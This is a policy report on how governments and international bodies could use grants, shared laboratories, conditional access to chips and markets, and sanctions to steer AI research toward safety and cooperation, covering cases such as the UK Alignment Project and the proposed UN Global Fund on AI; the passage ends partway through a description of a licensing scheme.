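# Funding, shared resources and sanctions as international tools for steering AI research toward cooperation and safety

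## What the tools are and which bodies hold them

Governments and intergovernmental organisations have several ways to influence what AI researchers work on and how carefully they work. They can pay for the research they want. They can control something researchers need, such as computing power, and give access only to those who accept certain terms. They can also penalise companies or states that break agreed rules. Proposals to use these tools on AI mostly aim for more safety research, which makes AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse, and more cooperation among the parties competing to build the strongest systems. Capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more, needs less encouragement because companies already have strong commercial reasons to do it. In this report, frontier developers are the companies and state projects that train the most capable AI systems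 of their time. In 2026 they include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Why AI research might need steering

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can keep outsiders from using it. Street lighting is the textbook example, and published safety research comes close. If one laboratory finds a way to detect deception in an AI model and publishes the method, its competitors can apply it without having paid for the failed attempts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, counts on this effect in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that other companies could adopt safety techniques once Anthropic had published them. The public benefits, but the laboratory that paid for the research has also helped its rivals.

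Suppose that a research programme costs $10 million and would save each of five developers $4 million in expected losses from accidents. Together they would save $20 million, but a developer that funded the programme alone would spend $10 million to save $4 million, so none of them starts. With n developers, a benefit of b to each and a cost of c, this problem arises whenever b < c < nb. A developer that waits for another to pay is a free rider, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists free-riding on others' safety investment among the reasons why measures that every party favours still do not happen.

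*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that safety research has high upfront fixed costs as well as benefits that spill over to others, and concludes that public grants remain essential for more exploratory research. It also suggests an unusual alternative, a compulsory insurance scheme in which the insurers or the AI companies themselves would in effect run a joint safety laboratory. The paper infers the need for grants from how research markets generally behave, and it leaves open how much of the safety work the world needs is exploratory rather than gradual improvement.

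Public money is easiest to justify for work that no single firm can turn into a better product. Gradual improvement often pays for itself, because customers want a model that follows instructions and does not embarrass them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes an attempt to make AI companies compete on safety, though he is an interested party and concedes that commercial incentives also drive a race to the bottom. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a synthesis by scientists from several regions, points to "areas of mutual interest", where developers would themselves benefit from sharing results widely.

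A second market failure, which would exist even with only one developer, is that many harms from AI fall on people who neither built nor bought the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI-generated intimate images made without the subject's consent, which harm the victim psychologically and socially but do not appear as a cost in the developer's accounts. Making developers pay for such harm does more to correct this failure than research grants, which do little.

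Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the race between AI laboratories to a standard puzzle in game theory. Two laboratories can each take care or hurry. If both take care, both are safer, but if only one does, the one that hurries wins the market. Each therefore does better by hurrying, whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up worse off than if they had both been careful. By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios reports that the signatories said "intense competitive pressure" prevents any laboratory from slowing down alone. Economists have begun to model the fear of disaster, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that this fear can also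 restrain rivals when they share it.

According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing to develop AI diverts time and resources from safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to work together on the safety problems they share. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a broad range of intellectual tasks, gives safety researchers less time with the AI models they both study and use as research tools. If developers replace their models twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use models at any given level of capability for safety work.

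In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competed against an opponent and chose between Safe and Unsafe development. They responded to the opponent's previous move and to their own place in the race, and those who were behind leaned more towards Unsafe. A stylised game is very different from a decision by a company's board, but the result suggests that position in a race matters as well as appetite for risk.

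The states that would do the steering face the same pressure. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that every major power claims to support "responsible AI" while arms-race language leads governments to delay or weaken binding rules. Fudenberg and Koh also note that some critics warn government action could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

The shortage of safety research and the race to build capabilities call for different remedies. A grant increases the supply of safety research, but a developer that accepts one has as much reason to hurry as before. Slowing it down requires changing what it gains by hurrying. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests that joint safety research among the laboratories could ease both problems, since it would also reduce the rivalry between them. That depends on whether researchers who share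 safety results also come to trust one another not to rush, and competitors can easily share results without developing that trust.

### Funding, conditional access and sanctions

Funding is the simplest tool. Governments or donors would pool money in an incentive fund and pay it out for safer or more cooperative AI research. Researchers could ignore the offer without losing anything, as householders can when a town council offers grants for loft insulation. Funders can also spend the money on a pooled resource, such as a computing cluster or a laboratory that several countries pay for and use.

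Conditional access lets developers use a resource only if they meet a condition. A community workshop, for example, might let members use the lathe only after they have taken a safety course. Members take the course without being paid because they want the lathe and cannot easily find another. In AI research, the resource could be compute (the specialised chips on which developers train and run their systems), a large market or a valuable store of data. The condition could be an outside safety test or a promise to publish safety results. Conditional access works only while the resource stays scarce, and it has no effect on a developer that already owns what it needs.

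A sanction is a penalty for breaking a rule or staying outside an agreement. A parking fine, for example, requires a rule, a warden who notices the car and an authority that can collect the money. If any of these is missing, drivers will park where they like. International sanctions may also take the form of a trade ban or exclusion from a programme.

The tools overlap. Suppose a group of states sells advanced chips only to countries that accept its safety rules. The sellers will call this conditional access, and a country that has never joined will call it a trade sanction. Both descriptions are fair. In practice, the tools differ in what their user must have. Funding requires money, conditional access requires control of something scarce, and sanctions require authority over the offender or at least the ability to hurt it.

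### How the idea took shape, 2016 to 2018

Much of the subject's vocabulary comes from Baum (2017), *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*. Seth Baum works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that first issued the article as a working paper (GCRI 2016). He distinguishes extrinsic measures from intrinsic ones. Extrinsic measures come from outside the research community and influence people who would rather do something else. They can be constraints, which require or forbid certain designs, or incentives, which make designs more or less attractive. Funding, conditional access and sanctions are all extrinsic. Intrinsic measures make researchers want to build beneficial AI, e.g. through professional norms, messengers they respect, or stigma attached to harmful work.

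Baum mainly argues that the second group of measures can determine whether the first succeeds. He observes that laws telling dog owners to clean up after their dogs are rarely enforced but mostly succeed, because owners broadly accept them. Other measures provoke the people they target. Some believe that a constitutional ban on flag burning in the United States would lead to more flag burning, as a protest against the ban. Baum also remarks in a note that penalties on finished systems are of little use against the worst outcomes, because no payment could make good the damage and there might be nobody left to collect it. On that view, a sanction has to take effect during research and development.

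These examples come from other fields because, as Baum says, there was little earlier work on AI to draw on, and the flag case is a conjecture. His warning is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about AI researchers, but no measurements support it. *Shaping economic incentives for collaborative AGI*, a 2018 forum post, repeats the warning more bluntly, saying that safety rules may cause resentment if developers see them as pointless annoyances. Its author is more hopeful about outside pressure, arguing that liability for workplace accidents gives firms a reason to build a safety culture, which may outlast the rule that prompted it. When a reader asked for a precedent, the author offered civil engineering, but admitted not knowing how much of its safety culture came from regulators and insurers and how much from engineers' own wish to avoid killing people. Another reader preferred voluntary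 codes that governments could later turn into law. The author replied that researchers always work under outside incentives, and that incentives nobody has designed are likely to be bad.

Meanwhile GoodAI, a Prague company that works on general AI, was putting the question to people from industry, universities and government. It held its first workshop in Prague on 29 May 2017. In *Avoiding the Precipice*, their account of the workshop, Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues (2017) look for a "robust incentive" that would push even unknown developers towards AI that is beneficial or at least controllable. They propose starting with cooperation that costs little commercially, such as joint training of talent, and admitting new members to alliances in stages so that trust can grow. They also sketch an anonymous "AI safety helpline" that would advise any developer without asking who they were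 or what they were building. Unlike conditional access, the helpline would reach secretive developers, but it would give them no reason to change course.

At a second workshop, held in Tokyo on 13 October 2017, participants asked what would lead an actor to join an alliance and stay in it, and how to get the winner of a race to honour agreements made before winning. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, who wrote the workshop report, warn that if regulation creates conditions developers find unacceptable, they may ignore it and risk punishment, much as a total ban on alcohol or gambling may drive the trade underground. Some participants doubted that a race was bad at all. They thought that competition focuses effort and brings out the best solutions, and that guiding the race might be a better aim. In response, the organisers reconsidered the title "AI Race Avoidance" for their planned prize competition.

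GoodAI held a workshop in Berlin with the Aspen Institute Germany and the Estonian embassy. Its *Report from Future with AI Workshop, Berlin* (2018) suggests that individuals might cooperate in return for a digital "bill of rights", and that companies and states would do so for a share of the wealth and knowledge that AI could generate. Access to larger markets would be the main attraction at first. In a single sentence, the report also suggests a "Global AI Fund" as a possible source of cash payments or a basic income for people in developing countries that automation might hit hard. Nobody would have had to do safer research to receive the money, so this would not have been an incentive fund. It has no direct connection with the Global Fund on AI that the UN later proposed.

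The competition ran from 18 January to 18 May 2018. It was one round of the multi-year General AI Challenge, for which GoodAI had set aside $5 million. GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race* records 194 registrations from 41 countries and 59 submissions. A panel scored the entries from 0 to 3 on each of five criteria: impact, feasibility, acceptance by those involved, integrity and novelty. Six entries won prizes of $3,000 or $2,000. They included a guild of AI engineers, a scheme of self-regulation and a theory of when states will coordinate. The judges concluded that no submission offered a complete and robust solution to all the pitfalls of a race, and the organisers planned to make the next round more concrete.

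It would be unfair to read much into that verdict, because the prizes were small and the open call lasted four months. The Tokyo questions were also hard because a private company can gather ideas and award prize money, but it cannot tax, license or fine anyone. Only a body with such powers can hold an unwilling developer to an agreement.

### Who can do what

Two kinds of international body matter here, and they differ in how much they depend on their members' consent. An intergovernmental organisation, such as the UN, the WTO (World Trade Organization) or the OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich democracies), has only the powers and money that its member states agree to give it. A supranational body, of which the European Union is the main example, can bind its members or their firms without asking each state every time. The table lists the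 formal powers of each and the treaty articles behind them.

| Body | Source of money | Legal force | Who can block action |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Compulsory dues, which the General Assembly divides among members (Charter, Art. 17); voluntary contributions for particular funds | Assembly resolutions on policy are recommendations (Arts. 10–14). Security Council decisions bind all members (Art. 25) and can include economic sanctions (Art. 41) | In the Council, any of the five permanent members (Art. 27). For voluntary funds, any donor can withhold its own share |
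| European Union | Payments from member states in line with national income, customs duties and smaller levies | Regulations apply directly in every member state (Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, Art. 288); some, including the AI Act, carry fines | For most laws, the European Parliament or a large enough minority of states in the Council. For the long-term budget and foreign-policy sanctions, any one state |
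| WTO | Members' dues, in line with their share of world trade | Rulings in trade disputes; if the loser does not comply, the winner may get permission to retaliate | Any member can block a new rule by formal objection. A losing party can stall a ruling by appealing to an Appellate Body that lost its quorum in December 2019 |
| OECD | Members' dues and voluntary contributions | Mostly recommendations, peer review and reporting. Formal decisions can bind members (OECD Convention, Art. 5), but the organisation cannot fine them | Any member that votes against; a member that abstains is not bound (Art. 6) |
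| National governments | Taxes and borrowing | Statutes, licences, fines, criminal penalties and export controls | The country's own legislature and courts, to the extent that its constitution allows |

National governments hold the widest range of tools and can use them fastest. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive restrict exports on security grounds without a new vote in Congress. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. These restrictions required no international agreement, but in Fortune's account they came with few rules and little transparency. They controlled who could use finished models and did not determine what laboratories study. Governments also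 decide how far competitors may cooperate. Amodei says that some forms of coordination among companies on the pace of AI are legally difficult and will need government support.

The EU comes closest to a state in having both money and the power to make binding law. A majority of its governments can pass a law over the objections of a few, but all of them must approve the long-term budget, which any large research fund would have to come from.

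The WTO's power is narrower than its reputation suggests. Its dispute rules, the Dispute Settlement Understanding, describe retaliation as the "last resort". The winning country retaliates by suspending trade concessions it had granted to the loser, and the WTO itself collects no fine. Under Article 22, the retaliation must match the harm done to trade, and the WTO permits it unless all members present, including the winner, agree to refuse. The WTO currently has no agreement on AI safety that a country could breach, so a state that imposed tariffs to punish unsafe AI research might well face a WTO complaint itself.

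The OECD works by comparison and publicity. It runs a reporting framework, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites, for the code of conduct on advanced AI that the G7 agreed under Japan's chairmanship in 2023. Such reporting can embarrass those who lag behind but can hardly compel them to act, and China is not an OECD member.

In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding used ChatGPT to help analyse the themes of 714 policy documents from the UN, the WTO, the OECD and NATO, dated from 2016 to March 2024. They found that the organisations' approaches largely complement one another. They recommend starting with fields such as health, farming and environmental monitoring, where cooperation brings clear benefits and raises fewer security worries. However, their evidence concerns what organisations write, and a member state gives up very little by agreeing on paper, so the documents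 are a poor guide to what that state would accept if the text carried a penalty.

The Charter of the United Nations lets the General Assembly discuss almost anything and charge members for the organisation's expenses, but on a subject like AI research the Assembly can only make recommendations. Only the Security Council can compel states to act. It must first find a threat to peace, a breach of it or an act of aggression (Article 39), and then win nine of its fifteen votes. Its five permanent members, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, each have a veto. China and the United States, the two states that lead in AI, can therefore each block any binding measure, including one against themselves.

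## The case for paying: grants, pooled funds and shared laboratories

For people who would start with funding, its main advantage is that a government can pay for more safety research without any other state's agreement. A grant needs a budget, a call for proposals and willing applicants, while a binding rule on AI research needs a legislature and, to hold across borders, a treaty that the leading states will sign. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, opened an international fund for safety research on 30 July 2025 and announced its first awards less than seven months later, in February 2026. If a grant turns out to be a mistake, the government loses some money and can stop. Grants should also cause less of the resentment that Baum feared from outside pressure, since nobody has to apply.

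The second argument is that good safety projects go unfunded because a laboratory that pays for them also helps its rivals. The British fund gives this some support. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in thirteen of all applications. Since many proposals to any open call are weak, the 41 projects that were shortlisted but not funded are a better guide to unmet need than the total number rejected, though the institute may have chosen the size of the shortlist to suit its budget.

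Supporters also expect joint work to build trust. Officials who share a grant panel or a laboratory have to agree on which risks matter, and they get to know the people they would need to call in an emergency. This is plausible, but the existing funds are a weak test of it because most of the contributing governments were already friendly. Canada and Australia have joined the British fund, but China has not. OpenAI and Anthropic are a more interesting case because they compete hard and both contribute. Nobody appears to have measured whether paying into the same fund has made them trust each other more.

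### How a grant steers research

The EU set the budget of Horizon Europe, its main research programme, at €95.5 billion for 2021 to 2027 and later trimmed it. The programme's rules show that a funder has many chances to influence a project, both before and after paying out the money.

The first is the call for proposals. The European Commission publishes work programmes after consulting a committee of member states, and each call sets out the budget and the results the Commission wants. One 2024 call was for "Explainable and Robust AI". A team that wanted to build a larger but less predictable model could not have won that money, however good its idea. But researchers learn to write in the funder's vocabulary, so a call may change how they describe their work more than what they do.

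A standard collaborative project needs at least three independent organisations, each from a different EU member state or country associated with the programme, and at least one must be from a member state. The programme's founding law, Regulation 2021/695, restricts it to civil applications and lets the Commission limit sensitive calls to organisations from particular countries. The Commission has also barred organisations established in China from "innovation actions", the projects closest to the market. The rules therefore require Europeans to work with one another, but they can exclude the researchers whose cooperation would matter most in a race between the United States and China.

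Independent experts score each proposal from 0 to 5 for excellence, impact and quality of implementation. A proposal normally needs at least 3 on each criterion and 10 in total. If a project develops or uses AI, the standard application form has asked applicants to show that the system will be technically robust to a degree that suits the risk, meaning that it is accurate, reproducible and able to cope with failures.

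Applicants also complete an ethics self-assessment, whose AI section includes questions on whether the system could discriminate against people, influence their decisions or form part of a weapon. Ethics experts screen the proposals the Commission intends to fund, examining serious cases more closely. They can clear a project or attach requirements, such as appointing an independent ethics adviser. Under Article 19 of the regulation, the Commission must reject or end a project that proves ethically unacceptable. The self-assessment questions come largely from human rights and research ethics, so a funder worried about AI systems escaping human control would have to add its own.

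The winning team signs a grant agreement that divides the work into packages, with deliverables and milestones. The Commission usually pays part of the money in advance, more after periodic reports and the balance at the end. It increasingly uses lump sums, which set the amount for each package in advance. A team loses the share for any package it does not complete, but it is still paid if it does the work and the experiment fails.

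If the team breaks the agreement, the Commission can withhold a payment or suspend the project. It can also cut the grant in proportion to the seriousness of the breach, terminate it and recover money already paid. Auditors may visit after the project has ended, and the Commission can bar an organisation from all EU funding for serious misconduct.

These powers matter for AI because they apply during research. The EU's AI Act exempts systems and models that exist solely for scientific research and development, so a grant agreement can impose duties at a stage the Act does not cover. But those duties do not extend to a company's other work.

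The size of the grant also limits what a funder can ask of recipients. If ten partners split a €5 million grant equally, each receives €500,000. A company will accept a condition that costs it €50,000 in extra testing, but it will not apply if the condition would delay a product by a month and cost €10 million. Once it has the grant, it can weigh the cost of complying against the risk of losing the money. If the funder detects one breach in five, and an offender repays the €500,000 and loses €300,000 in future grants, the expected penalty is 0.2 × €800,000, or €160,000. If complying costs more than this, the funder is relying on the company's honesty or concern for its reputation. Strict conditions will therefore tend to attract applicants who would have behaved well anyway.

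### The UN's proposed Global Fund on AI

The Global Fund on AI, the best-known proposal for a worldwide fund, would pay for skills, data and computing power in developing countries, not for safety research.

In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a group of experts, the High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), recommended a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide". The General Assembly took up the idea the same month, when it adopted the Global Digital Compact and asked Guterres for ways to finance AI capacity-building through voluntary contributions. He replied in July 2025 with the report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966).

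The report sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have unreliable electricity and internet connections, few trained people and usually no national AI strategy. Tier 1 countries typically have a strategy, some basic computing equipment in their universities or government institutions, and early trials of AI in fields such as health and farming. Tier 4 countries train their own large models. The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. Private investors rarely finance this stage because the returns are too low for the risk, which is the report's main argument for public and charitable money.

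Governments and philanthropies would provide most of the money, and the report suggests several ways to add to it. One is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of such transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower. The report's precedent is the charge on airline tickets that supports Unitaid, a global health agency. The charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year. Airline passengers in the participating countries have to pay it, whereas the platforms could stop donating at any time.

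Bonds would make money from donors' future payments available immediately. In the vaccine scheme that the report takes as its model, donor countries make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells bonds backed by these pledges, and the Gavi Alliance, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, can spend the proceeds at once. The donors' later payments go to the bondholders. The scheme nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years, but bonds cannot replace donors, because investors lend only against firm pledges. Creditor countries could also cancel debts if the debtors spent equivalent sums on AI infrastructure, training and institutions.

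In a speech in New Delhi in February 2026, which the United Nations published as *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*, Guterres set a target of $3 billion, the top of the range. He called it less than 1 per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, which is true only of companies that take in more than $300 billion a year.

By December 2026 the fund still appeared to be a proposal, with no public pledges from governments or companies. The United Nations page *Objective 5.9*, which tracks the General Assembly's request, lists only one milestone, the completed delivery of the report, and records no decision to create the fund. A related network for exchanging help with AI training and capacity was set up in Geneva in July 2026, according to *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage*, but such a network does not need $3 billion.

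The UN already has a small pooled fund for digital matters. The Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) reports total commitments of $8.6 million as of March 2026, from donors that include Germany, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the Gates Foundation. The proposed fund would be about 350 times as large, and it would have to raise the money while aid is shrinking. International Health Policies' *IHP News 898* (2026) reports that official development aid fell by a record 23 per cent in 2025 and that the UN's development agencies expect to lose 21 per cent of their revenue by 2027. Guterres is also leaving office at the end of 2026, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, by Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), calls his departure a critical moment for the governance of AI.

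Some donors do want to spend on AI in poor countries. The Gates Foundation has promised $1 billion over two years, mostly for health and education, according to *Бил Гейтс дава 1 млрд. долара* (2026), a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa that relays the Associated Press. The report does not link the money to the UN's fund. A large donor that can choose its own projects has little need of a steering committee on which it would be one of many members.

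The Global Fund for AI could still carry safety conditions. A/79/966 recommends paying some grants only when a country reaches milestones, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. The suggested milestones include training a given number of specialists and writing a national strategy, and setting up a government office to test AI systems could be another. The report also says that donated computing and training should follow the recipient's own strategy and "shared normative commitments", a phrase broad enough to include safety.

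These conditions would fall on the wrong countries. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, according to figures that Guterres quoted in Geneva in July 2026. A tier 0 country has no frontier developer to restrain. Its government would also have reason to resent the demand, since the report promises grants that respond to countries' requests and leave them in charge. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that in the 1,500 written submissions to the UN's dialogue on AI governance, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments on the fund's steering committee would probably have the same priorities.

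The fund would do better to pay for safety work than to demand it. The Advisory Body's original proposal included tools for testing models and safety solutions that any country could use. These would help a health ministry check a diagnostic system before buying it, but would not slow a race in California or Beijing. The fund could also place conditions on corporate donors. A/79/966 suggests that companies might supply services cheaply "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools", and the UN could limit such deals to companies that publish their safety tests. It is doubtful that a company would do much for access to the poorest markets. The UN would need rules for corporate donors in any case, and Tech Policy Press' *UN reaches consensus on AI now comes the hard part* argues that any new financing mechanism must guard against conflicts of interest.

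### Funds that pay for safety research

The British fund, the Alignment Project, is much closer to an incentive fund for safety. Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend and remain under human control. The project started with £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's share at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contribute, as do British, Canadian and Australian public bodies and several charities. Some contributions are restricted. Canada's contribution of up to $1 million is reserved for Canadian research, according to CIFAR, the Canadian institute that handles it, and Amazon offered up to £5 million as credit for its own cloud computing services.

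Universities, non-profit organisations and companies anywhere can apply to the Alignment Project for grants, subject to checks on who they are. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a two-stage selection process. Applicants first send a short outline, which assessors judge on whether the work is relevant, feasible, innovative and usable in practice, and whether the team can deliver it. Shortlisted applicants then spend about four weeks improving the proposal with a research sponsor, and a panel that excludes the sponsor assesses the result. Grants normally run from £50,000 to £1 million. The institute pays monthly in arrears, after receiving reports on milestones, so it seldom needs to recover money from a team that stops work. Small organisations without savings may struggle with this, but the guidance allows one advance payment in exceptional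 cases.

Each funder may also score applications by its own criteria before the final decision. This helps attract funders, but it gives AI companies some influence over which outside research gets funded. A company might favor research that makes its current models more obedient over research that questions whether anyone should build their successors. The guidance does not specify how much each funder's score counts.

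The first awards went to projects in eight countries and in fields ranging from economics to physics. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them, in language that people can read. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of rules and incentives to the control of AI. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce. These projects are too recent to judge by their results, but the awards show that a fund can bring in people who did not previously work on AI safety.

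Funding has been less steady than the launch suggested. In February 2026 the government said that a second round would open that summer. By August the AI Security Institute said on its page *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. A physicist might change direction for a year for one grant, but she would need some confidence that the money will continue before building a laboratory around the subject.

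AISI also runs smaller schemes, including a Challenge Fund that gives up to £200,000 per project. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, the fund is for research that would not otherwise take place. Any incentive fund should have this criterion, since paying for work that a company would have done anyway adds nothing. But it is hard to check whether a project meets it, because applicants know which answer the funder wants.

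Other governments also fund AI safety research. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme it ran with the donor Open Philanthropy. Applicants had to support any claim that a system was safe with a mathematical proof or an analysis confirmed by experiments. In 2024 Canada promised its AI Safety Institute C$50 million over five years, part of it for research grants. These sums are small compared with what the companies spend, and the programmes, like the Alignment Project, place no obligations on the companies.

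### Shared laboratories and the meanings of "CERN for AI"

Some safety research is too expensive for a £1 million grant. Studying how a very large model behaves may require thousands of specialised chips, engineers who can run them and access to the model. Universities seldom have any of these, so one answer is a shared international laboratory.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) describes a shared laboratory called the AI Safety Project. It would recruit leading researchers to study how to make advanced models reliable and harder to misuse, and would give them computing power, engineers and access to those models through agreements with the developers. The proposal is based on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states finance by treaty, and ITER, the international fusion project in France. The Safety Project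 need not be purely intergovernmental, since much of the expertise is in companies and civil society. Ho and colleagues expect access to be difficult, because researchers who can examine a model closely may also learn how to copy it, and a developer will want to protect both its trade secrets and the public.

Many people call this idea a "CERN for AI", but proposals under that name have little in common. LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open data for training AI, petitioned in 2023 for a public supercomputer with about 100,000 AI chips, where researchers would build models for anyone to use. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposed in *CERN for AI* (2024) that European countries and their allies build a laboratory for trustworthy advanced AI, at a cost of €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. It wanted to make AI systems safer and help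 Europe keep up with the United States and China. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) made the furthest-reaching proposal, for a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI.

People who support one version of a shared laboratory may oppose another. LAION's supercomputer would let more groups build powerful models, while MAGIC would reduce the number to one. MAGIC would also need an enforceable worldwide ban, so it loses the main attraction of starting with funding. The Safety Project falls between the two because it would study advanced models without having to build the strongest one or stop others from doing so. CERN is an awkward precedent even for the Safety Project, because its founding convention requires it to make its results generally available. A laboratory that found a new way to misuse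 an AI model could not safely follow that rule.

So far, governments have built something more modest. In November 2025 the European Commission launched a pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which brings together computing power, data and researchers, mainly to help scientists in other fields use AI. The pilot received €107 million from Horizon Europe, roughly 0.3% of what the Centre for Future Generations had asked for.

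Public computing programmes are the nearest thing to a shared AI facility that researchers can use today, and governments attach conditions to their use. EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating countries that buys supercomputers, had selected 19 "AI Factories" by October 2025. These centres offer computing time and advice, and give priority to start-ups and smaller firms. Companies can ask for a small trial, a faster award of up to 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) or a larger allocation after expert review. A project running 1,000 chips would use 50,000 GPU-hours in about two days. Applicants have to show that they come from an eligible country, that their work is civilian and that they have considered its ethics. They also report on how they used the time. The standard terms do not require them to test a model for dangerous abilities or to publish safety findings.

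The US National Science Foundation opened the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. Other federal agencies and technology companies contribute computing time, data and models, and researchers based in the United States apply with a short proposal. The first call was for work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, such as methods for testing systems, explaining their decisions or resisting attacks. For a few months, the pilot thus used scarce computing power to encourage safety research without a new law. Later calls admitted many other subjects in order to serve science more broadly. Applicants had to be eligible and propose a suitable topic, but their universities did not have to change how they conducted the rest of their AI research.

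Governments could ask for more. EuroHPC might, for instance, give its largest allocations only to teams that agree to an outside safety test and publish the results. A start-up with no other source of chips would probably accept. The condition would be reasonable for public money, but it would mostly affect small developers.

A shared safety laboratory would also have to hire experienced safety researchers, who are scarce. Many of them work for the companies that build the strongest models. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their Safety Project could draw these researchers away from where they are most needed. A researcher inside a company can study a model before its release and may persuade colleagues to delay or change it. After moving to an international laboratory, she might see the model months later, if the company allowed it, and would have no say in its release.

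Whether moving a safety researcher from a company to a joint laboratory does harm depends partly on how much companies share. Suppose there are n developers, and a researcher inside one of them produces one unit of useful work a year, of which a share s reaches each of the others. The total benefit is 1 + (n − 1)s. In a joint laboratory she produces q units and every developer receives all of them, so the benefit is nq. The move is worthwhile if nq is greater than 1 + (n − 1)s. With five developers that share half of their findings, she must remain more than 60 per cent as productive as before. If they share nothing, the threshold falls to 20 per cent, and if they already publish everything, she must be more productive in the laboratory than she was at the company. This calculation leaves out her influence on the company's decisions, which is a reason to set the threshold higher.

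Ho and colleagues suggest dual appointments, in which a researcher works for the joint laboratory and keeps a post or an advisory role at a developer. She would keep her access to the newest models and to the people who make decisions about them. But the developer could claim that some of her findings are confidential, and she would have a conflict of interest whenever the laboratory assessed its models. A contract could specify in advance what she may publish and exclude her from those assessments, but it could not oblige the developer to continue the arrangement. If the developer disliked the laboratory's findings, it could end her role there and her access to its models at the same time.

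## The case for conditions: chips and markets only for those who follow safety rules

The largest AI developers can turn down a grant, but they need chips, and few of them could give up American or European customers. Governments that control access to chips or these markets can therefore ask for safety tests in return, and they can offer the same terms to the states where developers work.

Chips and markets are club goods, meaning that members share the benefit and can exclude outsiders. Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year from customers in a group of countries, and outside tests and slower releases would cost it $150 million a year. A funder would have to offer more than $150 million every year to persuade the developer to accept them. The group can get the same result by closing its market to untested products, which costs its taxpayers very little as long as the developer complies.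 If the developer refuses, the group's own hospitals and businesses lose a product they wanted.

A club also becomes more attractive as it grows. If following the rules would cost a country's AI industry the equivalent of 20 per cent of its foreign sales, the country gains by joining only once members make up more than 20 per cent of its export market. The founders therefore need to include a few large markets before the threat of exclusion gives any other country enough reason to join.

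There is some evidence that agreements work better when they involve trade. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposed treaties and cites research by Hoffman and others, who found that treaties have been more effective when they deal with trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. But states sign trade treaties because they want the trade. An AI agreement would use trade to enforce safety rules, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-parties, so the record of trade treaties may not apply to it.

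### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most detailed scheme. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states. A company could sell AI to members only if its home country were certified, however careful the company itself was.

The founding states would first agree on minimum standards, and each would write them into its own law. Trager and colleagues sketch a version with three kinds of licence, all issued by national regulators:

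- A developer would need a licence to train or release any model whose training took more than a set number of calculations. They suggest 10^24, and would adjust the figure as methods improve.
- A company that trains models on a large scale would need a licence of its own, which would depend on its security and its past compliance.
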